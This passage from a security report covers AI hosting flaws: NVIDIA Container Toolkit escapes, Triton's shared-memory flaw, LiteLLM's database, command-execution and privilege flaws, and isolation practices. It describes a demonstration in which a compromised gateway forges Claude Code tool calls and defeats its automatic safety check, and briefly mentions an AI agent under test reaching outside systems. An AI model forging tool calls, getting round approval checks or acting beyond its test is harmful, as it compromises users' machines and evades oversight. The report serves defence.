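Replicate's two fixes closed the route through the network, but Wiz later reached the same queue through the machine on which the container ran.

A container shares its host's operating system kernel, and to use a GPU it also needs access to the host's graphics drivers. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit provides this access as the container starts, and part of the toolkit runs with administrator rights on the host. On a hosting platform, that part handles container images supplied by customers. If an image can influence what that part does, a customer may be able to take over the host.

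Wiz found one flaw of this kind in 2024 and another in 2025. The 2024 flaw, CVE-2024-0132, let a container see the host's file system. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit checked in advance that it would mount only permitted folders, but its own later steps could invalidate those checks. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes the 2025 flaw, CVE-2025-23266. A set-up program that ran as administrator on the host accepted settings from the container image, so a malicious image could make the program load the attacker's code. The flaw affected every version up to 1.17.7, although those before 1.17.5 were vulnerable only in one mode. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8 and told customers who couldn't upgrade immediately how to switch off the affected step.

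For either attack, the host only had to start a container from an image that the attacker controlled. Many AI hosting platforms will run a container image supplied by any paying customer. The host didn't have to be reachable from the internet.

Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) show in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* what the 2024 flaw exposed on two platforms. At Replicate, they used the host's files to find the password for the central queue, with which they could again access other customers' prompts and predictions. At DigitalOcean, the host held powerful Kubernetes credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines. These credentials gave access to customers' secrets, source code and models.

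*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) adds Microsoft's Azure and reports three different outcomes from the same flaw. One attack had only a minor effect, another got further into the provider's systems but alerted its security staff, and the third took over the service completely. The paper doesn't match the outcomes to the providers, but the takeover was probably at DigitalOcean, given what its credentials gave access to.

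All the major AI platforms that Ben-Sasson and Riancho tested were vulnerable to the escape, so the damage depended on what an intruder could reach outside the container. An intruder can do much less from a host that holds no password for a shared queue and no powerful credentials for the cluster, but can still alter the answers of any other tenant's model on that host. Wiz therefore argues that containers shouldn't be the only barrier between tenants.

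### Triton: control without leaving the container

An attacker who controls the inference server can alter its answers without taking over the host. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how an outsider without a login might do this to Triton, NVIDIA's open-source server for running models from many frameworks.

Triton's Python backend runs a model's code in a separate process and exchanges data with it through a private region of shared memory. Clients can also exchange large amounts of data with Triton through their own shared memory, which is faster than using a network. An error message revealed the private region's name, and Triton didn't check whether a region named by a client was private. An attacker could therefore give Triton that name, then read and change the data passing between Triton and the model's process.

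Wiz said that this could give an attacker full control of the server, including the ability to steal models and change their answers. It withheld the last technical steps and doesn't describe a test in which it altered an answer. NVIDIA received the report on May 15, 2025, and published fixes on August 4. Operators need version 25.07 or later of both the server and its Python component.

Running Triton in a container would have made it harder for the attacker to reach the rest of the machine, but it would not have protected Triton's answers, because the model, the shared memory and the answers are all inside the container. The toolkit flaws would not necessarily have helped the attacker get out of the container, because they required control of the image from which a container starts, and an intruder who has broken into a running container may not have that control.

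### Flaws in LiteLLM's own code

A gateway gives an attacker an even better position for altering answers, because one server may handle a company's requests to every model provider it uses. During 2026, researchers found several serious flaws in LiteLLM's own code, which affected even companies that had avoided its poisoned releases.

#### The database flaw

LiteLLM stores the keys it issues to users in a database, which may also hold provider keys. Versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 inserted the text of a caller's key into a database query, so someone without a valid key could send text that changed the query. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, an attacker could read the database this way and might be able to change it.

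*CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026) reports that the security company Sysdig saw the first attempt to exploit the flaw 36 hours and 7 minutes after GitHub's global advisory database listed it. The attacker had more than five days to study the flaw, because BerriAI had published its own advisory on April 20. But automated warning tools generally rely on the global listing, so operators who depended on them had only a day and a half to respond before the first attempt.

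The attacker's requests targeted three tables, which held the gateway's own keys, the provider credentials, and the gateway's environment variables. The requests also used a table's exact internal name, which suggests that the attacker, or an AI model helping them, had read LiteLLM's public source code. This kind of attack does not require a published exploit.

Clark saw no later use of stolen keys and calls the finding "not a confirmed compromise". One expert quoted by SC Media said attackers had used the flaw to extract secrets, which goes further than Clark's evidence. The lack of later use isn't very reassuring if the machine Sysdig was watching held no real keys, because an attacker would have had nothing to use.

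CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on May 8 and set a May 11 deadline for action. NIST also published its entry on May 8. Both came 12 days after the attempts that Sysdig saw, so a company that waited for either would have acted too late to block those attempts.

Version 1.83.7 fixes the flaw by keeping the caller's text separate from the query. BerriAI suggested that operators who couldn't upgrade turn off a form of error logging, which closed the path to the vulnerable query. Clark advises anyone whose vulnerable gateway was reachable from the internet to replace every key stored in it, even without proof of theft.

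#### The flaw in the preview function

LiteLLM can also connect models to outside tools through MCP, a common standard. Some of these tools run as programs on the gateway's machine. Administrators could preview a tool before saving it, and this preview started whatever program the request specified.

According to the CVE Program's record of CVE-2026-42271, LiteLLM checked only whether the caller had a valid key. Any employee with an ordinary key, or anyone who had stolen one, could run commands on the gateway's machine. The commands ran with the gateway's privileges, which were enough to read its provider keys and tamper with its answers.

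The LiteLLM flaw affected versions 1.74.2 to 1.83.6. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reports that on June 8 CISA confirmed attacks by adding the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. The fix in version 1.83.7 had been available for over a month by then. A listing doesn't include the victims' names or what the attackers did on their machines.

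Red Hat also had to fix components of its OpenShift AI platform, so a company could have been exposed through a larger product without choosing to install LiteLLM.

#### From ordinary user to administrator

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three flaws that together let an ordinary user become an administrator and run code on the server:

- **Permissions on new keys.** Users could create keys for themselves and choose which functions each key could reach. LiteLLM accepted choices that went beyond the user's own role.
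- **The user's role.** Users could edit their own records, and LiteLLM didn't stop them from changing the field that made someone an administrator.
- **Custom checks.** Administrators can upload code that inspects requests and answers. LiteLLM was supposed to run this code in a sandbox, but the code could escape.

Each part of the software was written as if an earlier part had already checked the user's rights. The function for editing users relied on the key check, which relied on a list of permissions that the user had written. An administrator of a single department did not need to exploit the first flaw, because that role could already use the function for editing users.

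Obsidian Security rated the combination 9.9 out of 10 for severity and reported it to BerriAI on February 19, 2026. BerriAI merged a first fix five days later and added the rest in stages, with version 1.83.14 the first to include them all. Obsidian Security dates that version's release to April 25, while The Hacker News (2026) gives May 2, the date shown on GitHub.

A company that upgraded to 1.83.7 because of the database flaw was still vulnerable to parts of Obsidian Security's chain. One that had stayed on 1.82.6, a safe choice during the March attack, also had the database and preview flaws, because pinning a version blocks fixes as well as poisoned updates.

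OSV lists another flaw, fixed in 1.83.0, that let any logged-in user change the gateway's configuration and run code through it. Within a few months, LiteLLM therefore had at least three separate flaws that let someone with an ordinary account take over the server.

### What an administrator can do on a patched gateway

Obsidian Security's researchers also demonstrated what an attacker could do after taking over a gateway. They routed requests from the coding agent Claude Code through LiteLLM, as a company might do to control costs. They then added malicious code as a callback, an ordinary LiteLLM feature that runs extra code on every request and answer and can be used for purposes such as logging.

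The developer in the demonstration typed only "hello". The callback replaced the provider's answer with a tool call the researchers had chosen. Claude Code was in a mode where an automatic safety check, instead of the developer, approves each tool call. But the check also used the gateway, so the callback could change the information the check relied on. Claude Code ran the command, which gave the researchers control of a command line on the developer's machine.

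Hidden instructions in a web page or document can also make an agent do something harmful, but only by influencing the model. Here, the attacker's instruction never reached the model, so training it to resist manipulation would not have helped. The safety check failed because it depended on the same gateway as the answers it was meant to check.

The researchers reached the server through flaws that BerriAI has since fixed, but an attacker with an administrator's credential doesn't need them. Obsidian Security found that in version 1.88.0, which included all the fixes, an administrator could still use the tool connections to run code on the server. The administrator can then install a callback that reads all the traffic and alters tool calls. LiteLLM reserves this kind of connection for administrators and limits which programs the connection may start, but the limit didn't prevent the attack.

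Obsidian Security calls this "a trade-off, not a bug", which is reasonable, because a gateway that can start programs for its administrators necessarily gives them some power over its machine. But a company may have given people administrator accounts to manage budgets or issue keys without realizing that each account also lets its holder rewrite every answer. Obsidian Security advises treating the administrator role as access to the machine itself.

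LiteLLM's master key is an administrator credential. Shriki found public gateways that accepted a default master key or required no login. On a gateway that accepts the default key, a stranger may be able to act as an administrator without exploiting a flaw.

The same danger applies to people who buy cheap model access from an unknown reseller. The reseller administers the gateway that handles all their questions and answers. A customer who connects a coding agent to such a service is trusting the reseller with the machine the agent runs on.

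### Real attackers and researchers

No account of these cases confirms that a real attacker altered a model's answers. Researchers made all the known changes in their own tests.

| Case | Who is known to have used it | Were answers altered? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 2024 | Researchers | Only those of their own model |
| Replicate's queue, 2024 | Researchers | Yes, in a test |
| NVIDIA's container toolkit | Researchers | Not reported |
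| Triton, 2025 | Researchers | Described as possible |
| LiteLLM's database flaw, 2026 | Real attackers | Not reported |
| LiteLLM's preview flaw, 2026 | Real attackers, according to CISA | Not reported |
| Obsidian Security's chain, 2026 | Researchers | Yes, in a demonstration |

Most of the evidence that nobody attacked the NVIDIA software is old. Dataconomy's *Wiz finds exploit chain in NVIDIA AI inference software* (2025) reports that a Wiz researcher saw no sign of attacks on Triton, but he was speaking the day after the fixes came out. According to GCVE (2025), CISA also knew of none on August 6, 2025, two days after the disclosure. For the 2025 toolkit flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* gives the same assessment, dated one day after Wiz published its research. Attacks often begin only after a disclosure, so these assessments don't cover the period when attacks were most likely.

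Attackers also have a reason to steal keys first, because altering answers is useful only if they have a particular victim or purpose in mind. Forged tool calls may change this, because an attacker who controls a gateway can use them to reach developers' machines and the credentials on them.

### How an operator or user could notice

A fingerprint check can reveal a replaced model, such as the one in Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle*, where the researchers swapped a file during an upload to Vertex AI. Detecting a later change to the answer, which the fingerprint check would miss, requires comparing the answer the model gave with the one that arrived.

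The most direct way to detect altered answers is to keep records at both ends. If the model provider or the inference server stores its answers, an operator can compare them with the answers the application received. The application's records must be kept where the gateway can't change them. LiteLLM legitimately converts answers into a common format, so the comparison should focus on the text and the tool calls. A tool call that appears only in the application's records is strong evidence of tampering.

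If no such records exist, the operator can send the same test questions through the gateway and directly to the provider, then compare the answers. Language models often word the same answer differently each time, so a difference in phrasing is weak evidence of tampering. An unexpected link, a changed account number or an extra tool call is more suspicious. The test can miss an attacker who alters answers only for certain users or subjects, so matching answers don't rule out tampering.

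Operators should also check which code the gateway runs on each request. Obsidian Security recommends reviewing every administrator account and every custom check. Callbacks from the configuration file don't appear in LiteLLM's administration pages, so operators have to read the file itself and compare the installed software with a clean copy of the same version. Doing this from another machine is better, because an intruder who controls the server can also control what its tools display.

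A user of a coding agent may notice an altered answer before the operator does, for example if the agent runs a command in reply to a greeting, or connects to an unknown server when asked about one file. The agent's local history shows which commands it ran, unless the attacker has used one of them to change the history. In the demonstration, automatic approval let the command run without the developer's confirmation, so the developer had no chance to spot it beforehand.

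Customers of a shared platform can't inspect its queue or its hosts. If they have their own copy of the model, they can run it on a separate machine with random variation switched off and compare its answers with the platform's. Small differences are still normal because hardware and software versions affect the calculations. People who use only a finished application, such as a customer asking about a late delivery, can do little except check important answers against another source.

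## Which isolation practices would have limited each case

A company notices a stolen key or an altered answer only after the damage has begun. The company in the invented fine-tuning example could have limited in advance what a hostile library in its training job could reach. That job held an OpenAI key, a Hugging Face write token, a personal W&B key and an AWS storage role. Suppose the company adopts one protective measure at a time and leaves the rest of the job unchanged.

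In 2026, AI agents under test also reached outside systems, as in OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face (discussed in Willison, 2026). The untrusted code in a job may therefore come from the model's own actions.

### Fewer secrets and narrower permissions

The script needs the Hugging Face token only to upload the finished model, because anyone can download the open model it starts from. The company can move the upload into a small separate job that doesn't install the training libraries. It can move the OpenAI grading there too, if the engineer can wait for the grades until training finishes. The only credentials a malicious library in the training job could then reach are the W&B key and the storage role. The library could still tamper with the model, though, and the upload job would publish the tampered version.

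BerriAI planned a similar division of its release pipeline after the March attack. Dholakia and Jaff list separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. The company also deleted about 6,000 open branches, which are parallel copies of the code on which an attacker might run build steps. This didn't help in October because the attacker could create new branches, and builds on them still had access to valuable secrets.

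Narrower permissions help with the credentials the job still needs. The storage role could allow the job to read only the folder of customer conversations and write only to a new folder for this run. A malicious library could still copy every conversation, since the job trains on them, but it couldn't overwrite earlier models. A Hugging Face token limited to one repository would protect the engineer's other repositories, and a W&B key limited to one team would protect the university laboratory.

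Isolation mostly takes up researchers' time. Each new dataset or output folder needs its permissions changed, and a mistake may go unnoticed until a long run fails to save its result. Writing a small test file at the start of the job catches that mistake early.

### Shorter lifetimes

The company could replace the OpenAI key with an access token that lasts an hour. A thief who copied the token could use it for at most an hour, but the hostile library could keep obtaining new tokens while the job ran. The other three credentials would be as exposed as before.

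Limiting credentials to one hour might have helped somewhat in October. According to Wiz, the attacker began testing stolen AWS credentials within about four and a half hours of the package's upload. If the tests began near the end of that period, credentials stolen before PyPI blocked the package would have been nearly three hours old or older, so a one-hour limit would have made them expire before they were tested. But the malware ran every time Python started, so a machine still in use could have sent the attacker newer credentials.

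### Restricting the metadata service

AWS recommends version 2 of its metadata service, which requires software to obtain a session token before it can request the role's credentials. Many proxies that an outsider could misuse to fetch a web address can't obtain that token. An administrator can also limit how many network hops the reply may travel, which can keep it from reaching containers with their own network.

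Neither setting stops the hostile library, because it can make the same requests as the script. To protect the role from the library, the company has to block the training process from the metadata service. A separate step can copy the conversations to the machine's disk before training and copy the model to the bucket afterwards. The library can still read the conversations on the disk and steal the three stored keys, but it can't browse or overwrite the bucket.

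Copying a large dataset takes time and disk space. If the GPU machine does the copying, the company also pays for the GPU while it sits idle.

### Egress control

The job has to contact AWS, Hugging Face, OpenAI and W&B. A strict rule allows only the addresses the job needs at those services, and would have blocked the lookalike addresses to which the LiteLLM malware sent stolen data.

Many companies allow their jobs to reach GitHub, so the October loader might still have read the name of the attacker's server from GitHub. But it couldn't have downloaded code from the server unless someone had allowed that server's address.

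A hostile library can still misuse the services that the job is allowed to contact. A rule that permits all of Hugging Face allows traffic to a stranger's repository as well as the company's. The library could also run up charges by using the OpenAI key from the training machine. Stricter controls can limit storage traffic to named buckets, or send other requests through a proxy that checks which account they use. Egress controls at the edge of the network don't stop traffic inside the network, such as the March malware's attempts to spread through a Kubernetes cluster.

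Outgoing internet access is easiest to block on a machine that only loads a model from disk and answers questions, because such a machine can usually work without it. A training script often has legitimate reasons to contact outside services. Digregorio and colleagues consider any connection to a remote server suspicious if it happens while a program is loading a local model.

Researchers notice egress control when a new package or dataset fails to download. With an internal copy of the package index, they need to request fewer exceptions. A team can also build the environment on a machine with internet access and run the job on one without it.

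### A broker that makes the authenticated calls

A credential broker is a server that holds the real key and makes authenticated calls on behalf of a job. garrit.xyz's *llmtee* (2026) describes a small broker for the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs. The broker's owner can create a separate key with a daily and monthly budget for each program or colleague. The broker replaces that key with the provider's real one before forwarding the request.

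If such a broker ran on another machine, the hostile library could not copy the OpenAI key. It could still copy the job's llmtee key, but that key is useful only to someone who can reach the broker. The library could also send its own requests during the run until the budget ran out.

llmtee learns what a request cost only after the answer arrives, so its developer warns that a key can exceed its budget by one request. A program that sends many requests at once could presumably exceed it by more, because all of them may start before the first cost is known.

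In the developer's test with a simulated provider, llmtee added a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds at 200 requests per second. It keeps working if its database is slow or down, but then it drops log entries, so an investigator can't assume the log is complete.

A broker concentrates risk in one place. llmtee keeps the full text of requests, which in the example would include sample answers based on customers' conversations. LiteLLM's gateway is a broker too, and someone who compromises it may get the keys for every provider it serves. According to LiteLLM, the March 2026 logging bug could also expose callers' keys to administrators and to anyone with access to the tracing system.

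Researchers also depend on the broker staying up. In September 2026, one company's LiteLLM gateways repeatedly ran out of memory and crashed when a model provider kept failing and a supporting database was unreachable, and thousands of requests failed. An experiment that contacted its provider directly would still have been exposed to the provider's failures, but would not have depended on the gateways.

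### A fresh environment for each run

Starting every job in a new environment prevents the hostile library from leaving a background service on the machine that would affect the next job. The library can still copy all four credentials during its first run. It can also replace the model in the bucket, where the replacement remains after the machine is gone.

A fresh environment can increase exposure if it installs the newest version of every library. A machine set up in February would have kept its older version of LiteLLM in March, while one created during the attack could have installed the malware. New environments should therefore come from an image or lock file that specifies exact versions.

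Notebook users lose the variables and partial results in memory when the environment disappears. Downloading large frameworks and models again also takes time. A shared cache that jobs can read but not change avoids most of the downloads without giving one job a way to tamper with the next.

### Containers, filtered interfaces and small virtual machines

The kernel is the part of the operating system that controls memory, files and network connections. Programs use system calls to access them. Types of sandbox differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel a job can reach.

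| Boundary | How it separates the job from the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Gives the job its own view of files and processes, but uses the host's kernel | Little overhead |
| Container with a filtered kernel interface | Blocks some system calls, or has a separate program handle most of them | Some software runs more slowly or not at all |
| Small virtual machine | Gives the job its own kernel and virtual hardware | More memory, a slower start and more work to set up |

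A flaw in the kernel can let hostile code in an ordinary container take over the host. Filtering system calls reduces the number of kernel functions the code can use to do this. Google's gVisor goes further by handling most system calls in its own program and passing a limited set to the host. Amazon's Firecracker and the open-source project Kata Containers run code in small virtual machines, so an attacker usually has to defeat the virtualization software to reach the host.

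A filter for model loading can be quite strict because models in the same framework behave so similarly. Digregorio and colleagues covered loading and inference in PyTorch and Keras, and inference in TensorFlow, with lists of 4 to 21 permitted kinds of action. Across all the lists, there were only 27 different entries. Checking the actions took between a thousandth of a second and about three seconds, after up to about two seconds of set-up. Their version records violations but doesn't block them, and they would use a faster way of watching system calls for continuous protection. Even a small virtual machine protects a credential only if the company keeps that credential outside it.

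### What GPUs complicate

A container shares its host's GPU driver, which is large and has privileged access to the machine. gVisor has to pass GPU requests to the same driver, so an attacker may still be able to exploit a driver flaw despite gVisor's filtering.

A host can instead assign a whole GPU to a virtual machine, which then runs its own driver. This gives stronger separation, but a small job may leave most of an expensive GPU unused. Some of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs can be split into partitions with separate memory, which reduces the waste. The host also has to reset a GPU before assigning it to another customer, so that no data remains in its memory. Some systems for running small virtual machines don't support GPUs.

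A filter on the container's system calls would probably not have stopped the 2025 attack on NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, because the vulnerable program ran outside the container. If the toolkit had run inside a small virtual machine, the same attack should have given the attacker control of that virtual machine, not the host. The attacker's gain would then have depended on whether the virtual machine also held other customers' work or powerful credentials.

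The protection a virtual machine provides also depends on what runs inside it. Systems such as Kata Containers usually create one virtual machine per pod. At Replicate, that would have put the model and the trusted director program in the same virtual machine, so the attack would still have been possible.

### Exact versions and fewer libraries

Pinning a package to a version number still relies on the package index to supply the right file. A team can also record each file's hash, so that the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. After the March attack, LiteLLM published hashes for the versions it had audited so that users could check their copies.

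Either kind of pin would have kept the malicious releases away from people who had chosen an earlier version.

A pin protects a team only if an attacker can't change it. BerriAI pinned the GitHub components in its build process after March and added a tool to find unpinned ones. In October, the attacker used the owner's account to change where the pipeline got LiteLLM's code, so correct pins elsewhere in the process gave no protection.

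Using fewer libraries is another way to reduce the risk. On May 11, 2026, researchers discovered the Mini Shai-Hulud attack, which had added malware to more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including version 2.4.6 of Mistral's Python library. LiteLLM says the attack didn't affect its software because it contacts Mistral directly over HTTP and doesn't install that library. However, this approach requires developers to write and maintain the code for those requests themselves.

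Pinning takes time too, because someone has to review and test each update.

### Waiting before an upgrade

Waiting before adopting a new release gives others time to find malware in it. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's dependencies, now waits three days by default, SecurityWeek reports. GitHub chose three days to get past the period in which most such attacks happen without delaying updates longer than necessary. Teams can change the setting.

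Python's installer, pip, has a similar option. According to longform.social, pip 26.1 can refuse packages uploaded within a chosen number of days, such as the last seven. Users can set this rule in pip's general settings so that it applies to every installation.

Waiting three days before installing new releases would have been more than enough to avoid both LiteLLM attacks, since PyPI blocked the malicious versions within about three hours in March and two hours in October. Either tool would have protected only the installations it controlled, so a server that fetched the newest Docker image would have needed a separate rule.

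Waiting to install a new release helps only if somebody examines it during the wait. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* reports that several security companies identified the October attack within six minutes. The published timeline shows no report to BerriAI until 27 minutes after the upload, so early detection didn't immediately lead to removal. The early detection does suggest that discovery no longer depends entirely on a user's laptop freezing, as it did in March. Malware that stays inactive for a week could still escape detection during the wait.

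The main drawback is that genuine fixes arrive late. Attackers tried to exploit LiteLLM's database flaw 36 hours after its global listing, well within Dependabot's three-day wait. Dependabot therefore exempts security updates from the wait. pip's rule is based on a release's age, so a user who needs an urgent fix has to override it for that installation.

Exempting security updates has its own risk, though, because malicious code inside a genuine security release would also reach users without delay.

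### PyPI's limit on adding files to old releases

One release of a Python library can consist of several files for different operating systems and Python versions, and pip installs the one that best suits the machine. The malicious LiteLLM release in October had seven such files.

Until July 2026, a project could add files to a release at any time, so an attacker with a stolen publishing token could have added a malicious file to a version people had trusted for years. A user who pinned only the version number might have received the new file, but an installer that also checked fingerprints would have rejected it.

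PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) announced that the index had closed this gap. PyPI knew of no attack that had exploited it. Developers had discussed the restriction in January 2024 and returned to it after the LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks.

The limit appears to cause little disruption. Some projects used to add files to existing releases to support a new version of Python. PyPI's staff checked the 15,000 most popular packages and found that only 56 had done this for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. In *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, a discussion among Python developers, one maintainer reported that the change had broken a nightly publishing test. The test reused an old version number on PyPI's practice site, where the same limit applies.

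A supporter of the change conceded in the same discussion that it doesn't prevent supply-chain attacks. The change makes them easier to clean up and gives more protection to people who pin versions without fingerprints. The change would not have affected either LiteLLM attack, because the attackers published new versions. PyPI also warns users not to rely on the limit yet, because software has no defined way to check whether a release is closed.

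### Replacing credentials after an exposure

A company should replace a credential as soon as someone else may have read it, because waiting for evidence of misuse gives a thief time to act. Jensen and Wang call the October attack "a strong illustration" of the danger of leaving an exposed key in use.

Updating the software doesn't make stolen keys safe. In Help Net Security's report on the October attack, Ilyas Makari of the security company Aikido advised everyone who had installed the malicious version to treat their credentials as compromised.

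Companies also have to know where their credentials are stored. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) lists hosting platforms, database services, AI gateways, laptops and build machines among the places that may hold copies. Six suppliers of such services and tools, including LiteLLM, disclosed leaks between October 14 and 21, 2026.

An attacker read around 3.2 million environment variable records from 321,810 accounts on the hosting platform Zeabur. Zeabur's administrator tokens had no expiry date and had not changed since January 2024. The company missed them when it replaced its credentials after an earlier breach in August.

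A customer may not hear about an exposure for weeks. An intruder copied internal data from the database service TiDB Cloud between September 9 and October 7, and the service's owner disclosed the theft on October 19, 40 days after the copying began. Credentials that expire, even after several weeks, offer some protection before customers know they need to respond.

It is safer to revoke the old key immediately and issue the new one only to clean machines. If the old key stays active until the clean-up is finished, the thief can use it for several more days.

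Revoking a key can stop a training run, which is a serious loss if the job has been running for a week. Giving each job its own key prevents one revocation from stopping everyone's work, and regular checkpoints reduce how much the affected job loses. Railway, another hosting platform in Heaton's list, told customers to replace all their environment variables and paused all deployments while it investigated.

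### Why rebuilding is safer than cleaning

Cleaning a machine removes only the malicious files that responders know about. If they rebuild it from components they have reason to trust, they don't have to find every change an intruder made.

After the October attack, a list of the files in the malicious package would not have included anything the loader fetched later. In March, responders who cleaned only the container where they found LiteLLM could have left the malware on other machines in the cluster.

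Responders should rebuild from a clean image, either one from before the incident or a new one made from pinned, checked files, and they should inspect its build instructions. They also need to compare saved models with earlier fingerprints before copying them to the new machine. Keeping an isolated copy of the old disk would help investigators.

Rebuilding a machine may take an hour or two for a team that keeps written build instructions. A researcher who has adjusted one machine by hand for months may need days and may lose work that was never saved elsewhere. Cleaning the machine instead saves time, but leaves continuing doubt about what is still on it.

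### Practices against cases

The table gives judgements of what each practice would have done for the organization at risk. These are inferences, except where an entry names the person or company that made the point.

| Case | Would have prevented | Would have limited | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's users, March 2026 | Exact pins or a three-day wait: the versions were available only for hours (LiteLLM says pinning protected its Docker image) | Egress control: blocks the upload, but not the spread inside a cluster. Fewer secrets, narrow roles, short lifetimes, metadata restrictions and brokers: less to steal. Fresh environments: remove the local background service | Small virtual machines: the keys are inside. PyPI's file limit: the versions were new |
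| LiteLLM's users, October 2026 | Exact pins or a three-day wait: same reason. Strict egress control: blocks the upload and the loader's server | Fewer secrets, narrow roles, short lifetimes, metadata restrictions and brokers: less to steal. Fresh environments: remove the loader | Small virtual machines and PyPI's file limit: same reasons |
| BerriAI's own accounts, October 2026 | Revoking the leaked key in May: the attacker entered with it | A narrow token for the agent platform: no power to override release rules | Pinning: the owner's account could change the pins |
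| Model file that opens a reverse shell | Strict egress control: the shell can't connect | Fewer secrets, narrow roles and brokers: less to take. Small virtual machines: protect the host. Fresh environments: remove anything left on the machine | Pinning: the first copy is already malicious |
| Training code that makes a model memorize secrets | Removing secrets from the training text: nothing to memorize | Short lifetimes: memorized keys may have expired | Egress control: the secrets leave in answers. Small virtual machines: the code only performs calculations. Fresh environments: the model survives |
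| Ray clusters open to the internet | None of the measures applied to the training job: strangers could submit jobs directly | Egress control: cuts off miners and reverse shells. Fewer secrets and narrow roles: less to reach. Fresh machines: remove footholds | Pinning: the attackers used a normal function |
| Default roles on Vertex AI and SageMaker | Narrow roles: the excess access disappears | Egress control: makes it harder to send credentials or data out | Shorter lifetimes: the credentials already expired. Fresh environments: each gets the same role |
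| UNC6426's takeover of an AWS account | A role that can't create other roles: no new administrator | Quick revocation of the stolen GitHub token: closes the first way in | Shorter lifetimes: one request was enough |
| Hugging Face's shared service, 2024 | Blocking the metadata service: closes the researchers' route to the cluster (Wiz recommended this) | Narrow machine roles: fewer secrets within reach | Fresh environments: each could reach the same service |
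| Replicate's shared queue, 2024 | Removing privileged network access or encrypting the traffic: no readable connection to take over (based on Replicate's account) | Separate virtual machines and networks for the model and the director: harder to reach the connection | One virtual machine per pod: both containers are inside |
| NVIDIA's Container Toolkit | Updating before an attack: removes the known flaws | Small virtual machines with the toolkit inside: keep the attacker off the host | Filtering the container's system calls: the toolkit runs outside the filter |
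| LiteLLM's database flaw, 2026 | Updating before the first attempt: closes the vulnerable query | Short-lived or narrow provider keys: less value in the database | Egress control: the attacker connects from outside. Waiting periods: can delay the fix |
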